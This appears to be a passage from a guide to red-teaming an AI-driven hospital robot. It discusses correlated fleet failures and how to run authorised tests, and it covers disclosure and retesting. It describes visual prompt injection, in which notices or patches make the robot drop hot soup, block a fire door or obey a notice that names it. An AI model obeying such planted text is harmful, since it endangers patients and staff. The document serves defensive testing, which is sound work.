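The calculation assumes that people react independently. A convincing notice might fool everyone, so the true chance could be lower. The example still shows where supervision can help. But if a patch makes the arm drop hot soup a second after the patch comes into view, no supervisor can react in time, so someone has to find the patch before the robot encounters it.

Results from guards don't carry over to robots so easily, because robots with the same software differ little from one another, unlike guards. Suppose an item has an independent 20% chance of getting past each of 20 guards. Suppose also that 20 robots run the same software version and all react alike, and that there is a 20% chance this version obeys a certain notice. The expected number of failures is four in both cases, but the chance that all 20 fail is practically zero for the guards and 20% for the robots.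 An attacker who finds the weakness in one hospital can use it in every other hospital that has the robot.

This similarity also makes robots easier to test. If the hardware and settings match across the fleet, a team can learn about all the robots from one and spend its effort varying the rooms. The team can also repeat a trial many times, because a robot with no memory of the last trial will react to the next one as if it were new, whereas a guard who has just missed a baton will look harder at the next bag and tell colleagues.

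Guards and robots also differ in how their weaknesses are fixed. Retraining 13,000 guards takes a long time and works better for some than for others, while a software update can protect every robot overnight or give every robot a new weakness. The risk of giving advance notice of a test is therefore different too. A nuclear plant can use the notice to prepare its guards, but a robot manufacturer can use it to train the model on the expected attack, so keeping the exact attack secret matters more than keeping the date secret.

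### A test campaign at the hospital

The people around the robot do learn from tests, so the hospital should test the staff's vigilance separately, covertly and sparingly. It can test the robot itself openly and repeatedly, with the controls and trial numbers already described.

**Authorisation.** Before testing begins, the hospital's chief executive, the building's owner and the manufacturer should sign a document that names the testers, dates, wards, software version and permitted manipulations. Each tester should carry a copy and the phone number of someone who will answer at any hour. Otherwise, a guard may rightly call the police.

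The rules of engagement should prohibit specific actions, such as bringing magnets near patients with pacemakers or touching medical equipment. Any staff member can stop a trial by saying an agreed phrase, and any real emergency ends it. Staff who take part in a test shouldn't be responsible for real patients at the same time, just as guards in a nuclear plant's security exercise shouldn't also be protecting the plant. Covert tests are an exception, so they must not create any danger that staff would need to deal with.

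The team should spend its first few days with porters, cleaners and nurses, listing as many specific vulnerabilities as it can. It should then choose which ones to test in trials and report those that are cheap to fix straight to the hospital.

**Independence.** The red team should not report to the manager who bought the robot. The manufacturer can have a week to object that an attack is unrealistic, but the red team decides whether to use it, and the final report includes the objection. During that week, the manufacturer should see only a general description of the attack, so that the exact wording of the notices stays secret.

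**Covert tests of staff.** While the robot is on another route, a tester puts up a harmless but unauthorised notice and records whether anyone reports it within an hour. Of the ward's staff, only the manager knows about the test. Unlike GAO, the hospital can choose the wards and times at random, so the result describes the whole hospital. If staff report 8 of 20 notices, the rate is 40%, with an exact 95% interval of 19% to 64% if the tests are independent. If they instead report three of the first ten and eight of the last ten, word may have spread, and the early tests are a better guide to ordinary vigilance.

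**Records.** Every failure needs a cause that somebody can act on:

| Vague entry | Useful entry | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error | The alert appeared on a screen in an empty office | Send alerts to the supervisor's phone |
| Staff not vigilant | Three nurses saw the notice but didn't know whom to call | Print a phone number on genuine notices |
| Robot malfunction | The model obeyed a notice that used the robot's name | Change how the robot handles text, then retest |

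The NRC protects the details of its exercises, and GAO gave Congress a restricted report on the guards in January 2025, then published a version without the sensitive details in March. The hospital can likewise publish the failure rates and keep the working patches and notices private. Complete secrecy would leave other hospitals exposed to the same weakness, so the hospital should tell the manufacturer at once, and the manufacturer should warn every other customer before the public summary appears. All of them should agree on the dates before testing begins. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* reported a dispute over GAO's report on veterans' facilities. The department's press secretary said that GAO had left out its comments, while GAO said that the department's message had arrived after the report went to the senator who requested it.

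**Repair and retest.** The NRC (2013) explained on its blog that inspectors who find a deficiency at a nuclear plant stay on site until temporary protection is in place, and that the agency later reviews the permanent repair. If a notice makes the robot block the fire door, the hospital should reroute the robot that day rather than wait for a software update. The robot can return to its old route once the red team has retested the repaired software with the original notice and new ones, and the hospital has decided it can accept the remaining risk. The hospital should repeat the covert tests a few months later, because by then some staff will have been replaced and others will have stopped looking for notices.
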